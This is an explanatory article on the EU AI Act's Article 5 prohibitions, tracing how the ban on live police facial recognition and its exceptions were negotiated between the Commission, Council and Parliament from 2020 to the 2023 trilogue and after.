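# How Europe came to ban specific uses of AI, and what exceptions do to such bans

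## What Europe banned and how its laws are negotiated

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and the EU amended it in the summer of 2026. Most of its articles set conditions under which companies and public bodies may sell or use AI systems, but Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, however carefully a system is tested or documented. The most contested entry is live facial recognition by the police in public places, which the Act forbids except in a few listed situations.

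An exception allows a use that a ban would otherwise prohibit, such as a police search for a kidnapping victim, if stated conditions are met. An exclusion places an activity outside the law's scope. National security, defence and military uses are excluded, so Article 5 does not apply to them.

### The prohibited practices

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a non-binding explanation of Article 5 by the EU's executive, sort AI systems into four levels of risk. The practices banned by Article 5 are at the top, as "unacceptable" risks. Next are high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, which companies may sell if they meet a set of requirements. A third group carries only transparency duties, and all other systems carry no duties under this scheme. The border between the top two levels matters most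 because, as the legal scholar García Majado points out in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, systems that Article 5 does not ban are often classed as high-risk. Police searches of recorded footage are one example.

Eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Two more, marked (ba) and (bb) below, have applied since 2 December 2026, after the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added them. (The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine practices in all, because it treats the two additions as one.)

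| Point of Article 5(1) | Forbidden practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Distorting people's behaviour with subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| (b) | Distorting behaviour by exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Same harm test |
| (ba) | Generating realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without consent | Suppliers of systems not meant for this can comply through adequate safeguards |
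| (bb) | Generating child sexual abuse material | National legal defences, for example for criminal investigations |
| (c) | Social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits | Applies only where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| (d) | Predicting that an individual will commit a crime | Applies only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
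| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet or CCTV footage | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| (g) | Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data |
| (h) | Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Three listed objectives, with prior authorisation |

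Every ban in the table has limits, but the live facial recognition ban is unusual in how many rules govern its exceptions. In the text of Article 5 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, six further paragraphs set out when and how police may use them, while no other original prohibition has any such paragraphs.

Breaking Article 5 carries the highest fines in the Act. Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets the maximum at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Most other breaches of the Act carry a maximum of €15 million or 3%. The penalties chapter began to apply on 2 August 2025, six months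 after the first eight prohibitions took effect, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The maximum fine may matter little for live facial recognition, though, because that ban binds police forces and bodies acting for them, and Article 99 lets each member state decide to what extent its public authorities can be fined. The European Commission argues that Article 5's prohibitions should be read narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and draw the heaviest fines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding reading.

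### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software works in three steps, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology. It finds a face in an image, converts the face's features into a numerical template, and compares that template with stored ones, giving each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software disregards any score below it. In live police use, the stored templates come from a watchlist of people whom the police or the courts are looking for. If a score is above the threshold, officers near the camera receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person.

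The UK has left the EU, so the AI Act does not bind London's police, but they publish figures for each deployment of live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a six-hour deployment on Ilford High Street on 6 January 2026, with a watchlist of 16,843 people and a threshold of 0.64. An estimated 18,285 faces passed the camera. The software raised 12 alerts, all of them correct, and officers made seven arrests. If the software checked every face against the whole watchlist, it made about 308 million comparisons. To produce the 12 alerts, it also had to process the faces of about 18,000 people who were of no interest to the police.

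Raising the threshold produces fewer false alerts, but more people on the watchlist walk past unnoticed, which the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls a missed alert. POST reports 2,077 alerts in London in 2024–25, of which 10 were false. That is about one alert in 200, which is the better guide to the chance that officers have been sent after the wrong person. As a share of the more than three million faces scanned, the same 10 errors give a rate of 0.0003%, which is the chance that a passer-by sets off a false alert. Eight of the ten involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to show much either way, but tests in 2025 on a different algorithm,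 often used to search recorded images, did find more false matches for Black and Asian faces.

Not every face scan is identification in the sense of the ban. The Act's definitions, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out with the recent changes, separate two tasks:

- Biometric verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be. An airport e-gate does this when it compares a traveller's face with the picture in the passport.
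- Biometric identification is a one-to-many search. The system starts with an unknown person and looks through a database for a match.

Article 5 concerns remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. In the European Commission's example of a metro station, ceiling cameras that identify passengers count as remote, but a ticket gate that passengers knowingly approach to scan their faces does not. Telling people that cameras are running does not make them actively involved. RBI also includes identifying people by their voice or the way they walk.

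The ban also depends on timing. Real-time RBI, such as live facial recognition, captures biometric data, compares it and identifies people without significant delay. Post RBI runs the same search later on recorded material, and the Act treats it as high-risk instead of forbidding it. In the guidelines' example of a concert, a system that screens visitors as they enter is real-time. If the organisers only film the entrance and the police search the footage after an incident, that is post RBI, even if the cameras and software are identical. The drafters treated the live version more strictly because it takes effect at once and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result.

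It is less clear how long a delay must be to count as "significant". The Act counts limited short delays as real-time, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment. The guidelines suggest that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. An officer who covertly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database may therefore fall under the ban, depending on the circumstances.

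### How an EU law is made

Three institutions negotiated the list in Article 5. The Commission proposes a draft law. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote, must then both approve the same text for it to become law.

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the Council then each worked out their own version. In Parliament, committees draft amendments and the full chamber decides on them by a majority of the votes cast. In the Council, national officials go through the text for months before ministers agree a common position. European Sources Online, an information service on EU affairs, dates the Council's position to 6 December 2022 and Parliament's to 14 June 2023.

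Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then try to merge the versions in a series of closed meetings called the trilogue. Parliament's team answers to its political groups and the Council's team to the governments, so each needs a text that a majority on its side will accept. The Commission has no vote on the result, but it has some leverage because the Council ordinarily needs unanimity to adopt a change to the proposal that the Commission opposes. Negotiators can combine unrelated articles in one bargain, so a concession on police powers may secure agreement on something else.

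Negotiators reached an informal deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. Such final votes seldom change the text, because by then a member of Parliament or a government that dislikes one clause must, in practice, either accept it or vote against the whole law. The 2026 amendment went through the same stages much faster. Parliament voted on it on 16 June 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2026), and the final regulation is dated 8 July.

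The Council's voting rule gives large countries a good deal of power over such a package. To pass a Commission proposal, the Council needs a qualified majority, which has two parts:

- at least 55% of member states must vote in favour, which means 15 of the 27;
- those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

Governments can therefore stop a law in two ways. Thirteen states of any size can block it by withholding their votes, because only 14 remain. A smaller group can also block it if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's population. If only those three vote no, the law still passes, even though the other 24 states represent well under 65% of the population, but it fails if Malta joins them. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against because it does not count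 towards the majority, so a government that wants concessions can cause alarm by declining to commit itself.

### Bright lines, rules and standards

Article 5 consists of capability-specific prohibitions, each of which forbids a particular thing that AI can do and leaves the rest of the technology lawful. A legislature that wants to restrict a capability can either name the forbidden act or require people to behave reasonably and let a court decide afterwards whether they did.

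Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when someone decides what is lawful. Lawmakers decide this before anyone acts if they write a rule, but leave it to a judge or official to decide afterwards, case by case, if they write a standard. Rules take more work to write, but they are easier to follow and enforce, so the extra work is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

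A speed limit shows how a fixed rule can be easy to enforce but sometimes give the wrong result. To enforce a limit of 50 km/h, a police officer needs only a radar gun and doesn't have to judge the driver. But the limit penalizes someone doing 55 on an empty road at dawn, who endangers nobody, and allows someone to do 45 past a school in thick fog. A standard that forbade "dangerous speed" would sort the two drivers correctly, but every ticket would lead to an argument.

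A bright-line ban forbids a described act outright, without asking whether the act was reasonable or proportionate in the particular case. The economist Thomas Schelling gave another reason to want such lines in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he considered why some limits in war hold although no court enforces them. His best-known case is poison gas in the Second World War. Enemies could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom, with no obvious answer. Schelling was writing about armies, and police forces answer to courts, so a parliament can draw finer distinctions than two enemies can. But part of his argument still applies, because a limit with no gradations leaves people nothing to haggle over, and outsiders can see when someone has crossed it.

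Whether the ban on real-time RBI is a bright line in this sense is open to dispute. The list of permitted objectives is closed, and police may not use the technology at all in a country whose parliament has passed no law allowing it. But a court or independent authority that receives a request has to decide whether the use is necessary and proportionate, which is the kind of judgement a bright line is supposed to avoid. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the Commission's view that applying Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment, but that remark covers all the prohibitions, so it is only weak evidence about this one. Kaplow treated the complexity of a law as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. By that distinction, a list of exceptions makes a rule longer without turning it into a standard, but the word "proportionate" does turn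 part of it into one. The ban is therefore a bright line for purposes outside the list and requires judgement for those on it. Police may not scan a crowd for a shoplifter, because shoplifting is not among the listed offences, and no judge can make an exception. If they are looking for a murderer, a judge has to decide whether the scan is necessary and proportionate.

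## How a ban on live facial recognition entered the draft law

EU law already restricted facial recognition before anyone drafted the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds companies and most public bodies, prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless one of a few exceptions applies. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, lets the police process such data only where strictly necessary, with safeguards and, as a rule, under an EU or national law that authorises it. A government that wanted live facial recognition in 2019 therefore had to pass rules for it and defend them as necessary, but EU law did not list the crimes serious enough to justify it. Between 2019 and 2023 the Commission, the Council and Parliament each tried to change what the law allowed, in different directions.

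### The moratorium of January 2020

The first plan for a ban came from the Commission's staff. Ursula von der Leyen, its president since 1 December 2019, had promised a legislative approach to AI within 100 days, and officials were preparing a White Paper, a document in which the Commission sets out policy ideas for comment. In January 2020 journalists obtained a draft from December. Stolton reported for the news site Euractiv, in *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, that one of its five options included a ban on facial recognition in public spaces for a fixed period, for example three to five years. This would give time to work out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. The ban would have covered shops and stadiums as well as the police, which made it wider than the one the Commission proposed in 2021.

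The officials did not recommend this option, however, and preferred to rely on existing data protection law. Drozdiak (2020), in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, quoted their objection that a ban "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". Drozdiak's report appeared on 17 January, and a version of the White Paper dated 21 January no longer mentioned a moratorium, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU Commission Publishes Its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) links the change to stakeholders' concerns about the plan. But officials had advised against the ban before the leak, so those concerns may only have ended an option that already had little support inside the Commission.

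In the final White Paper of 19 February 2020, the European Commission proposed to treat remote biometric identification as high-risk in every sector. It also promised a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify using it in public places. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* records that European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the lack of a moratorium the same day. The law had not changed, and each government could still decide whether its police needed the technology.

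### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

Fourteen months later the Commission proposed a ban after all. The public consultation on the White Paper had produced no clear answer. *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* (Christakis and Becuywe, 2021) reports that 28% of respondents supported a general ban on the technology in public spaces. Another 29.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it there, so 57% opposed its use under the existing rules. About 15% would have allowed it in certain cases and under certain conditions, and only 6.2% saw no need for further rules. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are a poor guide to what Europeans in general thought.

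France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark told the Commission that public security justified live facial recognition under strict conditions. *French White Paper on Internal Security Makes Several Proposals* (Christakis and Trotry, 2020) describes the French interior ministry's own plans, published in November 2020. Forty members of the European Parliament called for a ban on the eve of the Commission's announcement, according to Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*.

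The proposal of 21 April 2021 prohibited the police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions:

- targeted searches for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding, identifying or prosecuting people suspected of an offence in one of the 32 categories covered by the European Arrest Warrant, if the country's maximum sentence for it is at least three years.

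A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, normally in advance. The exceptions also applied in a country only once it had adopted detailed rules for them, and each country could allow all, some or none of the exceptions.

At a workshop five days after the proposal, some participants pointed out that the Law Enforcement Directive already prohibited law enforcement use of live facial recognition in principle, so the proposed ban changed less than it seemed to. Christakis and Becuywe, who organised the event in association with Microsoft, reply that the draft made two changes. It would have stopped national laws from allowing some uses, such as identifying people at a protest or searching for someone suspected of an unlisted offence, and it would have required prior authorisation, which the directive did not. The directive let governments choose their own purposes and defend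 them as necessary, whereas the proposal would have limited them to three.

Participants in the same workshop, including officials from three Commission departments, discussed why the Commission had gone no further. The main reason given was the limits on the EU's powers. Member states have given the EU authority over data protection, but they have kept national security, identity checks and most of the maintenance of public order. A total ban would have used data protection law to decide how national police forces work. The Commission instead set an outer limit and left each country to debate the rest, which Christakis and Becuywe call an attempt to "nationalise" the debate. Participants spoke on condition of anonymity, so readers can't tell which reasons came from the people who wrote the draft.

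An earlier draft, which Politico obtained on 13 April, would have given European bodies more control. Before approving a use, the national authority would have had to publish a summary of the plan for at least 15 working days and inform two European boards. A bracketed passage, which officials had not yet settled, gave the boards ten working days to object. The Commission dropped the whole procedure as too burdensome. It would have been hard to use in a search for a kidnapped child, but without it no European body had a say in individual authorisations.

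The ban was also narrow in whom it covered. *AI Act proposal*, a presentation to national officials by the Commission's Gross (2021), contrasted three "absolute" prohibitions with this one, which restricted only use, only by law enforcement and only in physical places. Companies could still sell live systems. The Danish football club Brøndby, which had scanned faces outside its stadium since July 2019 to spot banned fans, could continue under the high-risk rules and data protection law. Under the same rules, police could still search recorded footage with facial recognition, as they had done after the G20 summit in Hamburg.

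### Pressure from governments, regulators and campaigners

Governments objected that the proposal restricted the police too much. The country chairing the Council put their case to the other members in a note dated 31 May, Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The chair questioned whether the ban was proportionate when other users could run the same technology under the GDPR's exceptions. It also warned against limiting a technology before anyone knew the practical effects, and said that criminals accept no restrictions on their tools. It wanted the exceptions to fit realistic situations, such as a search for a missing child, and suggested a separate impact assessment for policing. These concerns are reasonable, but the note contains no case in which live facial recognition had found a child or stopped an attack, and no estimate of how often it might.

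Three weeks later the EU's data protection authorities asked for the opposite. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their joint opinion (EDPB and EDPS, 2021) called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context". The ban would cover faces, gait, voice, fingerprints, DNA and even the way people type. In the press release *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), the heads of the two bodies said that remote identification would mean "the end of anonymity in those places".

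The regulators argued that the Commission's exceptions would not work. They doubted that delay makes identification harmless, because police who identify protesters from recordings a week later may deter people from the next protest as much as live identification would. They also argued that a private security firm's system intrudes on passers-by as much as a police system does. The Council's chair cited private use, such as in the football stadium, as a reason to loosen the rules for the police, while the regulators wanted to extend the ban to everybody.

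The regulators' most serious objection was about how often police could invoke the exceptions. A request names one suspect or a limited group, but the cameras scan everyone who passes. A large city nearly always has somebody wanted for a serious offence, so the regulators expected that there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running the system continuously. Limiting scanning to a list of serious purposes would therefore not necessarily limit the amount of it. The regulators made this argument knowing that the proposal required limits in time and place. Their forecast depended on judges and national authorities approving one request after another, and nobody could test in 2021 whether they would.

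A coalition of civil society groups called Reclaim Your Face ran a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the Commission must formally consider if it collects a million signatures. The signatures also had to come from at least seven countries, according to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021). The initiative closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 signatures, about 8% of the target, and nearly 30,000 of them were German. The campaign wrote in *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) that it had refused on privacy grounds to use targeted advertising, which all six successful initiatives had used.

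The campaign nevertheless claims a good deal of influence, including on the ban in the April 2021 proposal. That claim is hard to assess, because the Commission registered the petition only in January 2021, and officials had been working through successive drafts of the law since at least November 2020. The campaign's influence in Parliament is more plausible. Campaigners met the members in charge of the draft law and delivered an open letter from 53 organisations, and in May 2022 both lead negotiators announced that they supported a ban. One of them, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, promised to table amendments himself to make the ban more comprehensive.

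By then Parliament had called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, in a resolution of 6 October 2021 on the use of AI by the police and courts in criminal matters. The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, a fairly narrow majority of 55% of those voting. It had no legal force, but it showed the Council that a majority in Parliament wanted to go further than the Commission had proposed. A month later Germany's incoming coalition government promised to rule out biometric recognition in public. The previous government had planned to install automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

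### The positions of the Council and Parliament

The Council adopted its negotiating position, known as a general approach, on 6 December 2022. The vote was unanimous, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), so Germany supported it despite the coalition's promise. Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, and the two positions departed from the Commission's text in opposite directions.

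| Issue | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live RBI by police in public places | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned, with wider exceptions | Banned, no exceptions |
| Live RBI by private users in public places | High-risk | High-risk | Banned |
| Post RBI | High-risk | High-risk | Banned, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's approval |
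| National security | No general exclusion | Excluded from the whole law | No general exclusion |

The Council widened the exceptions through small changes in wording. A threat no longer had to be "imminent", and threats to health or critical infrastructure now counted as well as threats to life and physical safety. Police could also use live systems to find people who had to serve a sentence. The Council kept the 32 categories of offence but let each member state add others, as long as its own law set a maximum sentence of at least five years for them. That change probably mattered most, because it let national parliaments lengthen a list that had been set at EU level.

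The exclusion of national security went further than any of these exceptions. Police who rely on an exception still need a national law and an authorisation, but the Act requires neither for an excluded activity. The line between ordinary policing and national security is often unclear in counter-terrorism, one of the main purposes for which governments wanted the technology. By October 2022, the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, was already treating the exclusion as settled, judging by a document described in Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center of AI*.

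In May 2023 the committees in Parliament agreed to remove all the exceptions for live identification. Before the full vote, the European People's Party (EPP), the chamber's largest group and a centre-right one, tried to restore some of them for cases such as terrorist attacks and missing people. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reports that the attempt failed after strong resistance from liberal and progressive members. In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023), EDRi said that members had listened to more than 250,000 people who wanted public spaces free of such systems. That is over three times as many as had signed the citizens' initiative.

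Parliament then adopted its whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. This result overstates support for a full ban on biometric surveillance, although press reports presented it as the majority for one. Members were voting on the entire law, including its rules for ChatGPT and for AI in hiring, so someone who wanted exceptions for finding missing children could still vote in favour. The vote on the October 2021 resolution, which dealt only with policing and criminal justice, better shows how divided Parliament was.

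Parliament's restriction on post RBI, the use of remote biometric identification on recorded footage, was new. *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (Law Society of Ireland, 2023) reports that under Parliament's position, police could search such footage only to prosecute serious crimes, and only after a judge had approved. This answered the regulators' objection about delay, but it also threatened a method that police forces were already using, which made a clash with the Council more likely. The Commission still favoured limited exceptions. Its vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, told the BBC after the vote that she wanted strict limits on real-time use, with room for cases such as terrorism or missing children. Parliament began negotiations with the Council the same day, with both the Council and the Commission in favour of exceptions.

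### Why a ban was on the table at all

By June 2023 all three institutions agreed that the law should ban live facial recognition by the police, and disagreed only about the exceptions. This is surprising, because several governments wanted the technology. One explanation is that European politicians had come to associate mass surveillance and social scoring with authoritarian states. Gross told national officials that the prohibitions covered practices "we don't want in Europe" because they conflict with EU values, and mentioned the danger of AI being used for social control. In Parliament, the Pirate Party member Patrick Breyer accused supporters of the technology of handing a weapon of oppression to present and future authoritarian governments.

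This language made a ban easier to defend, but it does not explain why the ban took the form it did. The Commission described social scoring and live facial recognition in the same terms, yet it prohibited social scoring by public authorities without listed exceptions and listed three exceptions for live facial recognition. Europe was also adopting the technology itself. The Italian city of Como had installed facial recognition in a park in 2019, with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and France was preparing a legal framework for its use in video surveillance. The moratorium in the leaked draft had a more technical stated aim, which was to gain time to study the risks.

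Existing data protection law explains more of how the ban entered the draft. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive already prohibited biometric identification unless an exception applied, and Article 5 of the AI Act has the same structure. The Commission based the ban on the EU's treaty power over data protection. Courts and regulators had also shown that the existing rules could stop projects. In February 2020 a French court ruled against facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools, and in April 2021 the Italian data protection authority rejected SARI, a live system police had acquired. Legislators who wanted a ban could therefore present it as a stricter version of familiar law.

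But data protection law was also an argument against a ban. In January 2020 Commission officials said it made a moratorium unnecessary, and the directive allows national laws to authorise police use. The regulators had limited influence on the Commission. The EDPS had called for a moratorium before the proposal and publicly regretted that the Commission ignored his call. The joint opinion came two months after the proposal, so it can't explain why the proposal included a ban, although Parliament's position later followed much of the opinion's reasoning.

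A third possibility is that governments gave up little by accepting the ban, because few police forces in the EU used live systems. The known cases were mostly trials and plans. A test at the Nice carnival in 2019 relied on participants' consent, and according to one workshop participant, German police stopped testing at Berlin's Südkreuz station because they had no legal basis for it. London's Metropolitan Police had more experience, but the UK no longer had a vote in the Council. The treatment of recorded footage also fits this explanation. French police already used facial recognition to search images of suspects, and in 2019 a man they had identified this way after a burglary in Lyon failed to persuade a court that the method was unreliable. The Commission left that practice legal, along with the live system at Brøndby's stadium, but banned live use by police, which was still mostly at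 the planning stage.

This evidence does not include a count of the police forces using live identification, and the technology's immediate effect gave the Commission a separate reason to treat it more strictly. Governments also worked to widen the exceptions, which shows that they valued the option of using the technology later. Parliament's attempt to restrict searches of recorded footage shows that some legislators were willing to ban a tool already in use. The Council, whose members are responsible for the police forces that would have lost that tool, kept those searches legal.

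## How the ban survived the final negotiations in December 2023

Parliament's negotiators entered the trilogue in June 2023 with a mandate that allowed no exceptions for live facial recognition by the police. Spain negotiated for the Council because it held the six-month rotating presidency. The Council's mandate had wider exceptions than the Commission had proposed. In December the two sides agreed on a ban with a fairly short list of exceptions, and Parliament got several other prohibitions in return for accepting them.

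### The exchange Spain proposed

Spanish officials outlined a possible bargain on 17 October, in an internal Council of the EU note to the member states' ambassadors. Parliament would accept exceptions for live remote biometric identification (RBI) and drop some of the bans it had added, with those practices classed as high-risk instead. The governments would accept the remaining bans, narrower exceptions and more supervision of the police.

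The Council's chair was now suggesting tighter exceptions than the Commission's, though the ambassadors had not yet agreed to any of its suggestions. Police would be able to use live RBI to find suspects in 16 categories of offence, half of the 32 in the Commission's proposal. Searches for victims would cover only abduction, human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of women and children. One possible safeguard was that only a judge could approve a use, whereas the Commission would also have let an independent administrative authority do so. Another was a regular report on how long each system ran, how many people were on its watchlist and how often it made mistakes.

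In public, Parliament still refused all exceptions. Tudorache told Euronews that month that Parliament wanted "a hard ban" on use in public places, Biometric Update reported. Negotiators discussed the package on 24 October without reaching agreement. News of a possible breakthrough came ten days later, and the law firm Akin summarised it in *Progress on Biometric Identification in the Draft EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023). Under the proposed deal, police could use RBI in exceptional cases, such as tracking down someone suspected of a severe offence, if a judge approved it beforehand or, where necessary, within 48 hours. Parliament would get a longer list of banned applications.

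A second Spanish note, dated 24 November, shows how little the governments were willing to add to that list. Its authors told the ambassadors that they knew of the member states' "very limited flexibilities" on prohibitions. They were writing to the governments themselves, which makes the remark better evidence than a similar statement to Parliament, where a negotiator has reason to exaggerate. According to this Council of the EU note, Spain would accept four of Parliament's additions:

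- a ban on untargeted scraping of facial images, to which national officials had already been open in October;
- a ban on emotion recognition, but only at work and in education;
- a "very limited" ban on sorting people by certain beliefs or characteristics;
- a limited ban on predicting crimes by individuals.

Remote biometric identification after the fact (post RBI) would stay legal as a high-risk use. Spain also wanted to keep almost all the special rules for police elsewhere in the law, but police would have to register their high-risk systems in a non-public database.

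### The dispute over AI models

In November a separate dispute over foundation models threatened the whole law. These are large AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that companies can adapt to many tasks. Parliament wanted binding rules for them. After a technical meeting on 10 November, objections from several governments, including France, put a December deal in doubt, according to Sidley's *EU Moving Closer to an AI Act?* (2023).

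France, Germany and Italy then agreed on an alternative in which developers would follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties for breaking them. The three governments feared that stricter rules would hurt their own AI companies, as the same law firm explains in *Latest Developments on AI in the EU* (2023). They had enough of the EU's population to block the law if one more state joined them, so Spain could not ignore them. On 1 December the ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate, which Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* describes as preparation for a potentially final round.

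### The Council's list of demands

During that round the Council gave Parliament a text headed "Prohibitions – final deal". The German news site netzpolitik.org published it with an article by Henning, *The Member States' Wish List*. The text shows what the governments were still asking for in the last days, and comparing it with the adopted law shows where they gave way.

| Issue | Council's list, December 2023 | Adopted law |
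|---|---|---|
| Offences for which police may use live RBI to find a suspect | 19 categories | 16 categories |
| Approval of live RBI | By a judicial authority; in urgent cases, police must apply within 48 hours | By a judicial or independent administrative authority; in urgent cases, police must apply within 24 hours |
| Post RBI by police | High-risk; users notify two authorities | High-risk; targeted searches need approval, but not the first identification of a suspect |
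| Sorting people by race, beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data | Allowed if the trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Banned, apart from labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Predicting crime | Ban on putting someone under investigation solely because of a prediction | Wider ban on predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Emotion recognition | Banned only at work and in education | Banned only at work and in education |
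| National security | Law does not affect governments' powers over it | Same, plus an exclusion for systems used exclusively for it |

The list of offences had grown again since October. The Council had removed racism and xenophobia but added computer crime, environmental crime, the seizure of aircraft or ships, and trafficking in cultural goods. Parliament got computer crime, trafficking in cultural goods and arson removed, which brought the number back to 16. Both the Council's list and the law cover only offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, one year more than the Commission had proposed.

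Parliament gained most on the bans on sorting people and predicting crime. It gained nothing on emotion recognition, because police and border authorities may still use it. The final law is more permissive than the Council's list on other points: an independent administrative authority, not only a judge, may approve live RBI; police may also use it to search for missing people; and the national security exclusion is more explicit.

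### The talks of 6 to 8 December

The final round began on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December. Minutes earlier, Parliament's other lead negotiator, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, had publicly conceded at an event that Parliament had to make some room for the exceptions the Council wanted. He said these had to be combined with independent supervision "so that the state does not control itself" (Baccini, 2023, *22 hours not enough*).

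The negotiators dealt with AI models first. According to an official who was present, the prohibitions came up only at six in the morning, when everybody was exhausted (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*). The negotiators suspended the talks early on Thursday afternoon, after about 22 hours, with a provisional agreement on models but none on police use of AI. Baccini reported that Parliament's team was under pressure to accept the Council's position almost entirely.

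Parliament's team was also divided. According to Henning, Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, both seem to have supported the Council's list for a time. García Pérez's party governed Spain, which wanted a deal before its presidency ended. Benifei, also a Social Democrat, opposed the list. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on counter-demands with more prohibitions.

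Talks resumed at nine on Friday morning. Negotiators examined proposals in separate rooms and spent much of the day on safeguards for police use, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. The Council was willing to accept bans in other areas but wanted as few as possible that affected security. Meanwhile, a coalition of civil society groups urged Parliament to hold out, writing that no deal "can be worth legitimising digital tools of oppression" in an open letter published by a French human rights league as *Lettre ouverte aux négociateurs de la loi européenne sur l'IA* (2023).

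The two sides reached agreement shortly before midnight, after about 37 hours of negotiation in total. Fortune (2023) called the limits on live biometric identification the trickiest point. Exhaustion probably affected the first discussion of the bans, but it explains the final text less well, because the negotiators had a break of more than 19 hours before returning to the subject.

### From the deal to the final votes

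Officials wrote the exact legal text after the political agreement, and in doing so they changed what had been agreed on post RBI. According to the first accounts of the deal, including Henning's, police could search recorded footage only for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* complains that governments later forced Parliament to delete the limit to serious cross-border crimes, reportedly under French leadership. The adopted law refers simply to "a criminal offence".

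Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who tracked the law for her group in Parliament, made a similar complaint. According to Table.Media's *The hard-fought compromise is at risk* (2024), she blamed the Spanish presidency for a text that no longer matched the agreement on crucial points, and called this "unspeakable". The institutions published no word-for-word record of the 8 December agreement, so outsiders cannot check how much the text changed. But Hahn and the campaign both describe a change in the same direction, and Parliament could have reversed it only by reopening the whole deal.

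France tried to reopen the deal over AI models. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv that it sought to delay the ambassadors' vote and gather enough opposition to win concessions or reject the text. Belgium, which had taken over the presidency in January, told governments to accept or reject the text as it stood. Germany decided to support it because its digital minister, Volker Wissing, had no allies within the coalition. Without Germany, France and Italy had only about 28% of the EU's population, well short of the 35% needed to block the text, and Italy did not want a fight.

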